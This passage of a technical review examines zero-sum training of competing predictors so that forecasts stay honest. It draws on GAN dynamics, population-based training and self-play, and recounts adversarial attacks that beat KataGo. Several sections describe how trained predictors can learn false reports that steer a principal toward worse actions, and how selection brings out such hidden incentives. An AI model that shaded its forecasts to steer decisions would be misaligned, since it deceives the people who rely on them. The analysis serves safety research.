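The check on above-median actions matters most for convergence, because in it the principal never takes four of the eight actions in a given context. A predictor that wrongly places an action in the lower half gets no direct correction for it. The predictor might still learn about that action from other contexts in which the principal takes it, since the same weights produce all the forecasts. The check suggests that generalisation, or a favourable starting point, can make up for some missing exploration. But a principal who tries half the actions still explores far more than one who takes only the best-looking action.

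Hudson presents the experiments as a test of the main theorem, in which the principal always takes the best-looking action. But the main experiments use softmax, which makes the problem easier by giving every action some probability. They therefore do not test the failure in which the principal never takes an underrated action.

The simulation also provides information that a real principal would lack. The gradient through the softmax compares the expected scores of all eight actions, and the ground-truth network contains the outcome probabilities for each. Outside a simulation, a developer would observe only the outcome of the chosen action, and would have to estimate the probabilities for the other actions or use a noisier policy gradient. People's reactions to a forecast are also harder to differentiate than a known formula. The results come from a world with 16 inputs and a single kind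 of principal, and Hudson regards more complex environments, especially with real data, as the natural next step.

Another gap is exploitability, the most that a rival could gain against the trained predictor by choosing its reports as well as possible. An honest predictor has an exploitability of zero, so measuring it would directly test whether training had reached the honest equilibrium. Let d(a) be the amount by which the trained predictor's expected score on action a falls short of an honest forecaster's. A rival that tells the truth gains the average of d(a), weighted by the probability that the principal takes each action. No rival can gain more than the largest d(a).

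A predictor with a low average error can still be highly exploitable. If it is 0.8 short on one action and perfect on the other seven, its average error is only 0.1, but a rival that could steer the principal to the badly forecast action would gain up to 0.8. The paper doesn't report exploitability, but Hudson has published the code, so other researchers could measure it by training a new predictor against the finished one and seeing how much it wins.

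### Would two separate models stay evenly matched?

In both experiments, one network supplies both forecasts. This avoids having one model that is consistently better than the other, which the original 2023 proposal for zero-sum training called the most predictable way for the method to fail. In the proposal's example, two models predict how users will rate films. They make similar personalised forecasts, except that the second always predicts a rating of zero for *Pulp Fiction*. The first model then gains whenever it can get someone to watch that film.

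The hope in the proposal was that two models trained together from the same level of performance would stay roughly equal, with competition closing any small gaps. One of its two authors was willing to bet that honest reporting would emerge in practice. A commenter later argued that models could not collude for long during training, because gradient descent would correct any persistently poor performance unless training itself failed or the models deliberately interfered with it. Hudson agreed that training would push in this direction, but not that the gaps were sure to become small enough.

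Gradient descent can shrink the gap between two models' errors without making the models equally accurate. Suppose two models have errors of 0.2 and 0.1 on the same action and, ignoring steering, both errors shrink at the same proportional rate. When the first error reaches 0.02, the second reaches 0.01. The gap is then a tenth of what it was, and the difference in Brier scores, which depends on squared errors, is a hundredth of what it was. The better model's error is still half the other's. The incentive to exploit the weaker model fades because both models' predictions approach the truth. If the weaker model is too small to represent the truth, or isn't trained on the data it needs, its error stops shrinking and the incentive remains.

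Another commenter proposed perturbing the inputs of a single model. In the film example, the developer might take a list of 1,000 ratings by one user and make two versions of it, each with ten ratings changed at random, for instance from four stars to five. Two instances of the model would each forecast from a different version, and neither would have a predictable advantage. The commenter added that randomly perturbing the network's internal activations would work in much the same way.

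Hudson thought the idea was worth exploring, despite the worry that discontinuous effects might distort the forecasts. For example, if a film is recommended only to users above some cut-off, changing one rating could move a user across it and make the two forecasts very different.

Dropout perturbs internal activations, so Hudson's later experiments tested a version of this second suggestion. The distortion Hudson had feared did not appear, at least when the principal's choice responds smoothly to the forecasts.

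Hudson's funding application on Manifund, *Avoiding incentives for performative prediction in AI*, proposed more ambitious experiments that would compare a single model with a jointly scored pair and test predictors with incomplete information. Hudson later reported using dropout masks to avoid training additional models, and concluded in the same report that private information made no difference in the toy world.

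That conclusion is stronger than the published evidence supports. The paper treats the dropout version as evidence about predictors with different information, but both forecasts start from the same context, and the masks change at random. So neither predictor has a lasting advantage on particular actions or can learn which action its rival usually gets wrong. A harder test would hide some of the context variables from one predictor throughout training, or train a large network against a small one, but the paper lists neither among its robustness checks.

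The theory doesn't fill this gap. Hudson tried at length to extend the honesty result to predictors with private information, and told Manifund that a solution was unlikely to exist without further unrealistic assumptions. Hudson considers the problem less urgent when the predictors are two masks of one model, because they have access to the same information.

### When selection brings out an unused incentive

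Hudson adds the steering term to the gradient by hand, but selection among models can reward the same behaviour without that term. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate.

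One of their tests is a small forecasting problem in which a learner predicts two random numbers, both with a mean of zero. The best forecast is zero for each. However, if the learner forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no variance at the next step. A forecast just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the second number but removes the first number's variance from the next step's loss. If that variance is 1, the learner lowers its expected loss by about 0.75 per step by making the first number predictable.

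Ordinary gradient descent almost never produced this strategy, because each update depends only on the current loss. With population-based training, learners often adopted it, although the loss function and the gradient steps within each learner were the same. This happened because learners that had made their own future easier tended to have better scores at selection, and so were copied.

In the other test, an agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward but lowers the next one by 1. The agent's training counts only the current reward, so the intended behaviour is to always defect. Agents trained by plain policy gradient did so. Krueger and colleagues also tried population-based training, with populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. Many of these agents learned to cooperate with their future selves, especially when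 the population was large and selection was frequent.

Population-based training brought out the incentive even when selection took place after every step, so the effect cannot be due only to selection having a longer time horizon than the gradient. Krueger and colleagues suggest that population-based training also exploits a correlation: an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step, and so is already in a more rewarding state. In one of two controls designed to separate these mechanisms, they replaced the population with a policy-gradient method that optimised reward over several steps, and cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step.

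The other control used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, and had no selection among learners. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time. This required a particular starting state and one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting; without that kind of start, the agent always learned to defect. So correlations in the data that an agent generates can bring out such an incentive even without selection.

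Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves the learners between copies of the environment. A learner that makes one copy easier soon leaves it, and another learner benefits. In both tests this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, although with ten learners and selection at every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Like a zero-sum score, context swapping passes the benefit of an easier environment to a competitor. Suppose that two learners in the forecasting test forecast the same two numbers, and each receives its own score minus the other's. The lower variance would help both equally, so the learner that forecasts just over 0.5 would fall 0.25 behind. Krueger and colleagues did not test relative scores, so whether population-based training would remain honest under such scores is still an open experimental question.

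They also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article increases their interest in its topic, and users are more likely to return if the top article interests them. The recommender is a network with 100 hidden units that learns to predict clicks. Across 20 trials with 20 learners each, population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and narrowed the range of users faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically dominated the site.

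Population-based training changed users less than ordinary training did when accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was above. A weak predictor may therefore look safe in a test that a stronger version would fail. Context swapping didn't help here. Krueger and colleagues think it doesn't suit this setting because the copies of the site develop different audiences, so the best predictions differ between them.

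### Follow-up work

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of Hudson's two experiments, or any experiment that trains two separately initialised networks on a zero-sum forecasting score. Most research on performative prediction addresses other questions, and the survey by Kehrenberg and colleagues organises the field around how a deployed model changes its data and which algorithms find stable or optimal models. In work with several learners, such as *The Reflexivity Threshold*, each learner usually minimises its own loss.

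The closest new experiments are in *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026), which uses competition to decide which information a principal needs to see. One agent proposes a simplified description of the possible outcomes, and another may add detail. Both agents earn more for simplicity, but if the added detail changes the principal's decision, the second agent receives a bonus taken from the first agent's reward. In equilibrium, the first agent leaves out only detail that would not change the decision, and the second agent adds nothing.

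Their first experiment uses images of handwritten digits. A judge network must recognise a digit from a few visible pixels, and a model chooses which pixels to reveal. The model acts as a sequence of agents, each of which sees the previous agent's selection and makes a new one. An agent scores better for revealing fewer pixels, gains points if the pixels it adds change the judge's answer enough, and loses points if the next agent's added pixels do the same.

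After 400 training steps, the model revealed an average of 34.9 pixels for one digit and 54.3 for a pair, out of 784 pixels per image. The judge was still right more than 98.5% of the time. In one run, the model first revealed more pixels, then fewer, and eventually dropped some that the judge needed. Competition corrected this overshoot without producing a lasting cycle. Adding pixels became advantageous again, the number rose briefly, and the model then settled on small selections that kept the necessary detail.

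Hudson and colleagues then trained eight open-weight language models, with 3 billion to 550 billion parameters, to choose tests that help a judge decide which of two programs is better. The number of tests fell for six models and rose for the other two, with the largest increase for the smallest model. Accuracy changed little for most models but dropped significantly for one. The researchers conclude that the smallest model couldn't learn the mechanism on a task this difficult, while the largest models gained little because they could already choose well.

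These experiments train with a policy gradient, which avoids one limitation of the earlier ones because it doesn't need to differentiate through the judge. But the models choose which genuine pixels to reveal, so they can mislead the judge by omission but cannot report a false probability. The paper describes a way to combine the new mechanism with zero-sum forecasts and proves that the combination has an honest equilibrium when both agents have the same beliefs, but its experiments do not train that combination. As in Hudson's earlier work, a single model plays every expert.

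## Evidence from generative adversarial networks

Nobody has trained competing predictors at scale, but researchers have trained pairs of networks against each other since 2014, mostly to generate images. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of a *generator*, which turns random noise into an image, and a *discriminator*, which takes real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. GANs are the best-documented case of gradient training in a zero-sum game between deep networks.

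### A generator against a discriminator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, gave the two networks a single score. With x for a real image, z for the noise and G(z) for the image made from it, the score is

V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Training adjusts the discriminator D to raise V and the generator G to lower it.

If half the images are real, V is twice the discriminator's expected log score on the question "is this image real?" The log score is strictly proper, so the discriminator's best answer is the true probability,

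p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x))

where p_data and p_gen are the frequencies of the image among real and generated images. An image that makes up 2% of the real images and 6% of the generated ones should get an answer of 25%. Against a discriminator that always answers correctly, the generator can lower the score only by making the question harder. The question is hardest when every image is equally likely to be real or generated, which happens only if the generator's distribution matches the data. The discriminator then answers 1/2 everywhere and V is −log 4, or about −1.386.

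Goodfellow and colleagues also prove convergence to this point. The proof assumes that the discriminator reaches its best answer before every generator update and that the updates act directly on the generator's distribution. Real training changes network weights instead, and *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) notes that the proof does not apply there because it depends on convexity. In practice, developers alternate one or a few discriminator steps with one generator step.

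### The Dirac-GAN

The smallest GAN that fails to converge has two parameters. In the Dirac-GAN of Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, every real data point is the number 0, and the generator always outputs the number θ. The discriminator gives a number x the rating ψx, where a high rating means "probably generated". The score is

L = f(ψθ) + f(0), with f(t) = −log(1 + exp(−t))

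The generator lowers L and the discriminator raises it. For very small steps, this gives

dθ/dt = −f′(ψθ)ψ

dψ/dt = f′(ψθ)θ

The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0, where the generator matches the data and the discriminator is flat. Since f′(0) = 1/2, the matrix of derivatives at that point has zeros on the diagonal and −1/2 and 1/2 off it. Its eigenvalues satisfy λ² + 1/4 = 0, so they are ±i/2. An eigenvalue's real part measures attraction and its imaginary part measures rotation, so there is rotation here and no attraction. The circling is exact at any distance, because

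d(θ² + ψ²)/dt = −2f′(ψθ)θψ + 2f′(ψθ)ψθ = 0

Near the equilibrium, this is the game V = xy from the earlier discussion of cycling, with gradients half as large. Simultaneous steps of any fixed size spiral outwards. While θ is positive, the discriminator's slope ψ grows and pushes θ down. The slope is steepest when θ reaches 0, so it pushes the generator past the correct answer.

A *gradient penalty* charges the discriminator for having a slope. In the Dirac-GAN the penalty is (γ/2)ψ², which adds −γψ to dψ/dt. The eigenvalues then satisfy λ² + γλ + 1/4 = 0, so

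λ = −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − 1/4)

Both eigenvalues have negative real parts for every γ above zero, so training that starts near the equilibrium converges to it. At γ = 0.2 the path still circles the equilibrium, but its distance from it halves about every 7 units of time. At γ = 1 the rotation disappears. A much stronger penalty slows training down again, because a nearly flat discriminator gives the generator only a very small gradient. At γ = 5, one eigenvalue is only −0.05.

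Mescheder and colleagues extend this to general GANs with two penalties. R1 penalises the discriminator's squared slope at real images, and R2 does so at generated ones. Either makes training converge locally if the generator can reproduce the data and some regularity conditions hold. The Wasserstein GAN, a popular remedy that replaces the log score with a transport distance, does not converge on the Dirac-GAN with a fixed number of discriminator steps. Neither does its gradient-penalty version, which pushes the discriminator's slope towards 1 instead of 0.

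Damping the generator can also make training converge. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) pulls the generator towards a running average of its own past weights and proves that any positive amount of this pull makes the Dirac-GAN converge locally.

### Where larger networks settle

The local theorem assumes that the generator can match the data. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) proves that without this assumption there may be no equilibrium to converge to. For example, the real data might be normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, while the generator's standard deviation cannot exceed 1. The closest match is then a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best discriminator against it rates extreme values as more likely to be real. If that discriminator stayed fixed, the generator could gain by shifting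 all its output to one side, so the pair is not an equilibrium, and the theorem shows that no other pair is either.

Farnia and Ozdaglar also trained three standard GANs on handwritten digits and on celebrity faces for 200,000 generator steps, then froze the discriminator and kept training the generator. At a Nash equilibrium, the generator's loss could not have fallen. In all six cases it fell quickly, and the images lost all their quality. The networks were therefore not at an equilibrium, though one may still have existed. When the researchers instead let the discriminator respond within a limited distance of its trained state, the images kept most of their quality.

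Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, computed the largest eigenvalues of the joint dynamics, and of the curvature of each network's loss, for GANs trained on a mixture of two normal distributions, on digits and on small photographs. Most of the trained pairs had reached a point that attracts training, where the eigenvalues of the joint dynamics had large imaginary parts, which indicate strong rotation around the point. But the generator's loss there curved downwards in some directions, so the generator could have improved against a fixed discriminator, and the point was not a local Nash equilibrium. The generators still scored well on standard measures of quality.

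Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball on a saddle, which rolls off if the saddle is still but stays in the middle if the saddle rotates fast enough. Rotation likewise stabilizes a point that is not a Nash equilibrium in the linear forecasting game when the outcome follows the published forecast with a slope b between 1/2 and 1. So even if a trained pair of predictors is not at a Nash equilibrium, their forecasts may still be correct.

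### Mode collapse

Training can also settle on a generator that reproduces only part of the variety in the data. A *mode* is a cluster of similar examples, such as all images of the digit 7, and *mode collapse* occurs when a generator leaves out modes or produces near-copies within them. Goodfellow and colleagues already warned of a "Helvetica scenario", in which a generator trained too long against an outdated discriminator maps many noise values to the same image. *On Convergence and Stability of GANs* (Kodali, Abernethy and colleagues, 2017) attributes mode collapse to undesirable local equilibria.

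The simplest way to measure mode collapse is to count the modes a generator produces. The StackedMNIST dataset combines three handwritten digits into each image, which gives 1,000 equally common modes, and a separate classifier identifies which of them appear in the generator's output. DCGAN, a design from 2015, produced 99 of the modes, and the later StyleGAN2 produced 940.

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, trace the missing modes to the loss. If a single boundary separates all the real images from all the generated ones, a generator can lower its loss by moving its images just across that boundary, whichever modes they land in. Their model, R3GAN, uses a paired loss from Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*, which judges each generated image against a real one:

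E[f(D(G(z)) − D(x))]

Huang and colleagues cite earlier work that reports that this loss has no bad local minima corresponding to missing modes, and that a path along which the loss never rises leads to the right generator. They point out that gradient descent may not find this path, and prove that without a penalty it sometimes does not converge. They also prove that it converges locally with the R1 or R2 penalty, by showing that all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, as in the Dirac-GAN.

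They then trained a small network on StackedMNIST with each combination of loss and penalty. The last column measures how unevenly the generated samples are spread across the modes, with zero meaning that all modes are equally common.

| Loss | Penalties | Modes found | Divergence from equal frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Classic | R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
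| Paired | R1 only | Training diverged | – |
| Classic | R1 only | Training diverged | – |

With R1 alone, both losses satisfy a theorem on local convergence, but training diverged with both. Huang and colleagues explain that a new network starts far from the equilibrium, where a penalty on real images does little to control how the discriminator behaves on generated ones. Local convergence of competing predictors near honesty calls for the same caution, because their training may also start too far away for the result to apply. In the second row of the table, training was stable but 307 modes were still missing, which shows that instability and missing modes are separate faults, although people often treat them as one.

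The full R3GAN design also covers all 1,000 modes and lowers the divergence to 0.029. On photographs, its output is more varied than that of earlier GANs and about as varied as that of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps.

Counting modes does not measure the variety within them. Another common measure, *coverage*, is the share of real examples that have a generated example nearby, but one generated example can cover many real ones. *CADMA* (2026) therefore pairs each generated example with at most one real example. It tested both measures on seven clusters by gradually moving generated points from six of them into the seventh. The average error was 0.204 for ordinary coverage and 0.019 for the paired measure.

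Lin, Huang and Liu (2026) show in *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* that this loss of variety can persist under gradient penalties. On data arranged in a ring, a GAN with the R1 penalty reached nearly every part of the ring, but its coverage was only 0.37. Training the generator so that a second network could tell which noise value had produced each output raised coverage to 0.84. R3GAN still mapped many noise values to similar outputs on their synthetic data.

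### Scaling up since R3GAN

Larger GANs now train successfully if the learning rate is adjusted to their size. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2025) combines R3GAN's loss with the transformer architecture that language models use. On a standard test with 1,000 classes of photographs, its largest model achieved a Fréchet Inception Distance of 2.18, which was the best result for a single-step generator. This metric compares the statistics of real and generated images, and lower scores are better. Enlarging the networks often made training diverge, because wider networks change their outputs more at each training step. Lowering the learning rate in proportion to the width solved this.

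Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Flow Models*, found that training diverged when they switched to a standard transformer. They argue that this happened partly because the adversarial loss doesn't specify which image each noise value should produce. Infinitely many assignments give the same distribution, so the generator keeps drifting among them. Adding a penalty for mapping noise values to distant images singled out one assignment and stabilised training. Their deepest model reached a Fréchet inception distance of 1.94.

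The gains do not extend to every task. *When Does Adversarial Refinement Help?* (2026) reports a negative result from adapting R3GAN to fill gaps in time series.

### How the two games differ

Lin, Yang and colleagues contrast GANs with language models, which learn from text that supplies a definite probability for each next word. Competing predictors are like language models in this respect, because if an action succeeds half the time, the correct report is 0.5 whatever the rival reports. In a GAN, however, the discriminator's correct answer to the same image changes from 25% to 50% as the generator improves. The generator has even less information, since it learns about the data only through the discriminator.

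For two predictors of an outcome they can't influence, the matrix only pulls the parameters toward equilibrium, whereas for the Dirac-GAN it only rotates them around it. Limited network capacity is also less of a problem for predictors than for GANs. Even if a predictor is too small to represent the truth, its best attainable forecast of a fixed outcome doesn't depend on its rival, so an equilibrium exists where a GAN might have none.

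The games come closest when a published forecast moves the outcome. For b = 1/2 and a rival that does not see the published forecast, the linear equations are

dx/dt = −y

dy/dt = x − 2y

Near its equilibrium, the Dirac-GAN with γ = 1 follows the same equations at half speed. The publisher corresponds to the generator, which has no damping term of its own, and the rival corresponds to the discriminator. But the game between publisher and rival needs no added penalty, because the rival's incentive to be accurate produces the damping term −2y.

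GAN instability is therefore weak evidence that competing predictors will circle the honest equilibrium instead of converging to it. It is more relevant when forecasts strongly affect their own outcomes, or when networks' early errors are large enough for steering to matter.

Among competing predictors, the nearest equivalent of mode collapse is a pair that agrees on a wrong forecast for an action nobody tries. Both systems perform well on what they produce or try and badly on what they leave out. But a GAN's discriminator receives real images of the missing digits throughout training, so a better loss can get the generator to produce those digits, as R3GAN's did. The predictors receive no outcomes of the untried action, and changing the loss can't supply any.

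The collapse of variety within modes has no such equivalent among predictors as long as outcomes keep arriving. Suppose a predictor forecasts 0.5 in two equally common situations where the true chances are 0.2 and 0.8. Its expected Brier score is 0.09 worse per forecast than an honest predictor's, and the gradient pushes the two forecasts apart. A GAN's loss does not directly penalise the generator for producing the same image from different noise values.

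### Which remedies would help predictors

A gradient penalty would usually harm predictors, because it pulls them towards a flat function and honest forecasts have to vary. This problem doesn't arise for a discriminator, which should end up flat. If training added 0.05 times the squared difference between the two forecasts in the last example to their average Brier loss, the best reports would be 0.25 and 0.75 instead of 0.2 and 0.8. Pulling a predictor towards its own running average avoids this bias, because a predictor that has stopped changing equals its average. This could damp any rotation, but it would slow learning.

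R3GAN's paired loss corrects a fault that competing predictors don't have. Like the zero-sum score, it subtracts one rating from another, but it then passes the difference through a curved function f, so each real image affects the gradient for the generated image paired with it. The zero-sum score is a plain difference, so for a fixed outcome the rival's score doesn't affect a predictor's gradient. Applying a curved function to the zero-sum score could destroy the incentive to be honest. In the extreme case, only the sign of the difference counts. If the rival reports 0.5 for an event with a true chance of 0.6, every report above 0.5 then wins 60% of the time, so reporting 0.6 does no better than reporting 1.

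Training one player faster is more promising. In the Dirac-GAN it doesn't help, as Mescheder and colleagues found, because neither player has any damping to speed up. In the linear forecasting game the rival does. If the rival learns κ times as fast as the publisher, its equation becomes

dy/dt = κ(2bx − 2y)

The determinant is 4κ(1 − b)², which is positive for every b except 1, and the trace is negative if κ is greater than 2b − 1. At b = 1.5, training moves away from the honest forecast if the publisher and rival learn at the same speed, but converges to it locally if the rival learns more than twice as fast as the publisher. A developer could arrange this by updating the rival several times for each publisher update, much as GAN developers give the discriminator extra steps.

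Hyun and colleagues' learning-rate rule also applies, because at the same learning rate, a wider network is more likely to overshoot the fixed point of a self-defeating forecast.

The GAN technique most relevant to the untried action is *instance noise*, which adds random noise to the images before the discriminator receives them. Mescheder and colleagues prove that it makes the Dirac-GAN converge locally. The noise gives the discriminator data in regions where it would otherwise have none, much as a principal who sometimes chooses at random gets outcomes for actions that would otherwise go untried. Adding noise is easy for a GAN developer, whereas a principal has to carry out the randomly chosen action.

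## Evidence from self-play in games

Competing predictors all do the same job and earn points for doing it better than each other, whereas a GAN's two networks do different jobs. Game-playing programs are closer to predictors in this respect. Many of the strongest programs learned by *self-play*, in which a program plays against copies of itself and training makes the moves that led to wins more likely. Self-play has produced superhuman players in several games, but some of them lose to opponents that an amateur could beat.

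### Skill and rock-paper-scissors

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, describe a game by a function φ(v, w), the expected result for player v against player w, where φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v). A game is *transitive* if every player has a rating f and the result is the difference in ratings:

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

A game is *cyclic* if each player's results average to zero over all possible opponents, as in rock-paper-scissors, where every choice beats one alternative and loses to another. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one.

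In a transitive game, a player can train against anyone, because whatever improves the result against one opponent improves it equally against all. The choice of opponent matters more when the difference in strength is converted into a probability of winning, as in chess ratings. That probability levels off near 0 and 1, so a strong player learns almost nothing from beating a weak one. Self-play avoids this by supplying an opponent of equal strength. But it assumes that a version that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions, which can fail in a game with a large cyclic part. In two such games, where players divide limited resources between several contests, Balduzzi and colleagues found that training against a population of past players worked much better than self-play.

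*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) compares real games to a spinning top, where height represents skill and the width at each height represents the number of cycles among players of that skill. In this model, cycles are most common among mediocre players and become rarer among stronger ones.

### How cycles can arise between predictors

If the action is fixed, the zero-sum score is one predictor's expected score minus the other's, which is the transitive form, so the more accurate predictor always wins. The score also doesn't level off as chess ratings do, so a predictor's gradient is the same even against a very poor opponent. The same is true with many actions if the principal ignores the reports when choosing among them.

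Cycles are possible when the predictors' reports influence which action is taken. Suppose two actions each succeed with probability 0.5, and the principal takes the action with the highest report from either predictor. Three predictors, A, B and C, give the reports shown below for actions 1 and 2. Each result is the amount by which the predictor in that row wins or loses under the Brier score.

| Predictor | Against A | Against B | Against C |
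|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.60, 0.45) | 0 | +0.03 | −0.01 |
| B (0.30, 0.58) | −0.03 | 0 | +0.0836 |
| C (0.50, 0.20) | +0.01 | −0.0836 | 0 |
| Honest (0.50, 0.50) | +0.01 | +0.0064 | 0 or +0.09 |

When A meets B, the highest report is A's 0.60, so the principal takes action 1. A's squared error there is 0.01 and B's is 0.04, so A wins by 0.03. When B meets C, B's 0.58 leads the principal to action 2, where C's forecast is very poor. When C meets A, A's 0.60 leads back to action 1, where C is exactly right. So A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, although C's average squared error over the two actions is seven times A's. The honest predictor loses to none of them. (Against C, the two actions tie at 0.50, and the result depends on which one the principal takes.)

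The theorem of Balduzzi and colleagues gives the size of the cyclic part. Each player's rating is its average result in a league of A, B and C, with its result against itself counted as a draw. The ratings are 0.0067 for A, 0.0179 for B and −0.0245 for C. By rating alone, B would beat A by 0.0112. The cyclic part adds 0.0412 to each of the three wins in the cycle, so A beats B by 0.03.

This example shows that such cycles exist, but not that gradient training follows them. If A and B train against each other with small gradient steps, the principal takes action 1 until A's report on it has fallen to 0.58. The principal then alternates between the two actions as the highest report on each declines. Every report moves towards 0.5, and both predictors become honest without resembling C at any point.

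The example also depends on the two actions being equally good. If the best action is better than every other by a margin g, then once all errors are below g/2, no report on another action can exceed the highest report on the best one. The principal then always takes the best action, and the game between these predictors is transitive. Like the games that Czarnecki and colleagues describe, this game has fewer cycles at higher levels of skill. When two actions are equally good, however, cycles exist at every level of accuracy. Dividing all the errors of A, B and C by ten leaves the same cycle, with winnings a hundred times smaller.

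### Training against past versions

The standard way to prevent cycles is to train against many opponents instead of only the latest. In *fictitious self-play*, the learner looks for the best response to an even mixture of all its past versions, and in two-player zero-sum games that mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) extended the idea to a *league* for AlphaStar, a program that plays the real-time strategy game StarCraft II.

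The league had three kinds of player. Main agents trained against themselves and all past players, with more games against the opponents that beat them most often. Main exploiters trained only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses. League exploiters looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. In 44 days, the league created almost 900 players, and the final main agents ranked above 99.8% of ranked human players.

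In a smaller experiment, Vinyals and colleagues compared plain self-play with methods that included past opponents. Each learner's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training, was 46% under plain self-play and about 70% under the other methods. Plain self-play still achieved a high rating, so a rating alone would not have revealed the forgetting. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a blog post about the same system, the team added exploiters because even fictitious self-play didn't produce strong enough agents.

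This fix can create a new problem for predictors. Suppose a learner trains against a frozen copy of B. If the learner is honest, the principal takes action 2 because B reports 0.58 for it, and the learner wins by 0.0064. If the learner instead reports 0.59 for action 1, the principal takes that action. The learner's squared error is then 0.0081 and B's is 0.04, so the learner wins by 0.0319, about five times as much. The principal loses nothing because the actions are equally good. But if action 2 had a true chance of 0.52, the false report would still win by 0.0319, compared with 0.0036 for honesty, and the principal would take the worse action.

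Hudson's result that zero-sum competition removes the incentive to influence the principal's choice therefore doesn't extend to such an opponent. An opponent that is still training would lose this weakness over time, because whenever the principal takes action 1, training on the outcome corrects B's report of 0.30. A frozen opponent never improves, so the incentive to influence the choice persists.

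Gradient training responds to this incentive if the principal's choice varies smoothly. Suppose the principal applies the logistic rule with β = 10 to the more favourable report on each action. A learner that starts out honest and trains only against frozen B then raises its report on action 1 to about 0.57 and stays there. If half of its matches are against a detached copy of itself, it settles at about 0.54. Training against old or weaker copies can therefore teach an honest predictor to steer the principal's choice.

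A developer can avoid this by putting a stop-gradient on the principal's choice. The opponent's score then has no effect on the gradient, so training against old copies is harmless but has little benefit. AlphaStar's practice of favouring the hardest opponents would also help, because the most accurate past versions are the least exploitable.

Exploiters could be more useful to predictors than old copies. If an exploiter reports 0.59 on action 1, the principal takes that action, and the outcomes show that B's report of 0.30 was too low. If B trains with a stop-gradient, it learns from those outcomes without learning to steer the principal's choice. The exploiter would provide exploration, which is missing when the principal always takes the action that looks best. But the exploiter would have to find reports large enough to change the principal's choice, and gradient steps cannot find them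 when the slope is zero.

### A superhuman program with a blind spot

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by self-play and is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained new programs, called adversaries, against a frozen copy of it. An adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but could not inspect its weights.

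The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo when KataGo chose moves without search, meaning without examining possible continuations. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, and its training took 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. After the researchers blocked that strategy, a second adversary won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around a smaller group, then capturing the whole ring. This adversary used less than 14% of KataGo's training compute and won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

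The adversaries beat KataGo but lose to amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo. The spinning-top picture did not hold in this case, because a large cycle remained at a superhuman level of skill. Wang and colleagues also found that the attack worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and that human experts could carry it out unaided.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of self-play games from positions typical of the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others:

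- The extra positions stopped the original adversary completely. Further training then brought its win rate back from 0% to 92%, at 8% of the computing cost of the defence. A later adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even with 65,536 search steps per move.
- Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence produced a version that beat all but the last of the adversaries from those rounds. A newly trained adversary won 81% of games against it at 512 search steps, using less than 5% as much computing. At 4,096 steps, however, that adversary won only 4%.
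- A version built on a different kind of network, a vision transformer, lost 78% of games to a retrained adversary.

Defending against any fixed attack took little compute, but the defences didn't generalise to new variants that looked almost the same to humans. Changing the network didn't help, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the problem. An opponent that is equally strong and judges positions the same way may never create the situations that would expose a shared mistake.

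凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (August 2026) reported that the Go champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by deliberately playing messy, weak-looking moves. Ke claimed that this works even when the program starts with a nine-stone advantage. His account is anecdotal, but it fits the research on this weakness.

A predictor and its exact copy make the same mistakes, so if one underrates an action that the principal never takes, the other does too. A rival predictor that exploited such mistakes would have less power than an adversary in Go. The Go adversary makes half the moves, so it can steer every game towards the one kind of position that KataGo misjudges. A rival predictor can influence which action the principal takes in a situation, but not which situations arise. If a predictor has an exploitable error in one situation out of a thousand, the rival's average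 gain is a thousandth of its gain in that situation. The error is also simpler to correct. In Go, the right evaluation of a ring of stones depends on many further moves, whereas a forecast has a fixed target, and training on outcomes of the neglected action moves the predictor towards it.

### Damping the cycles

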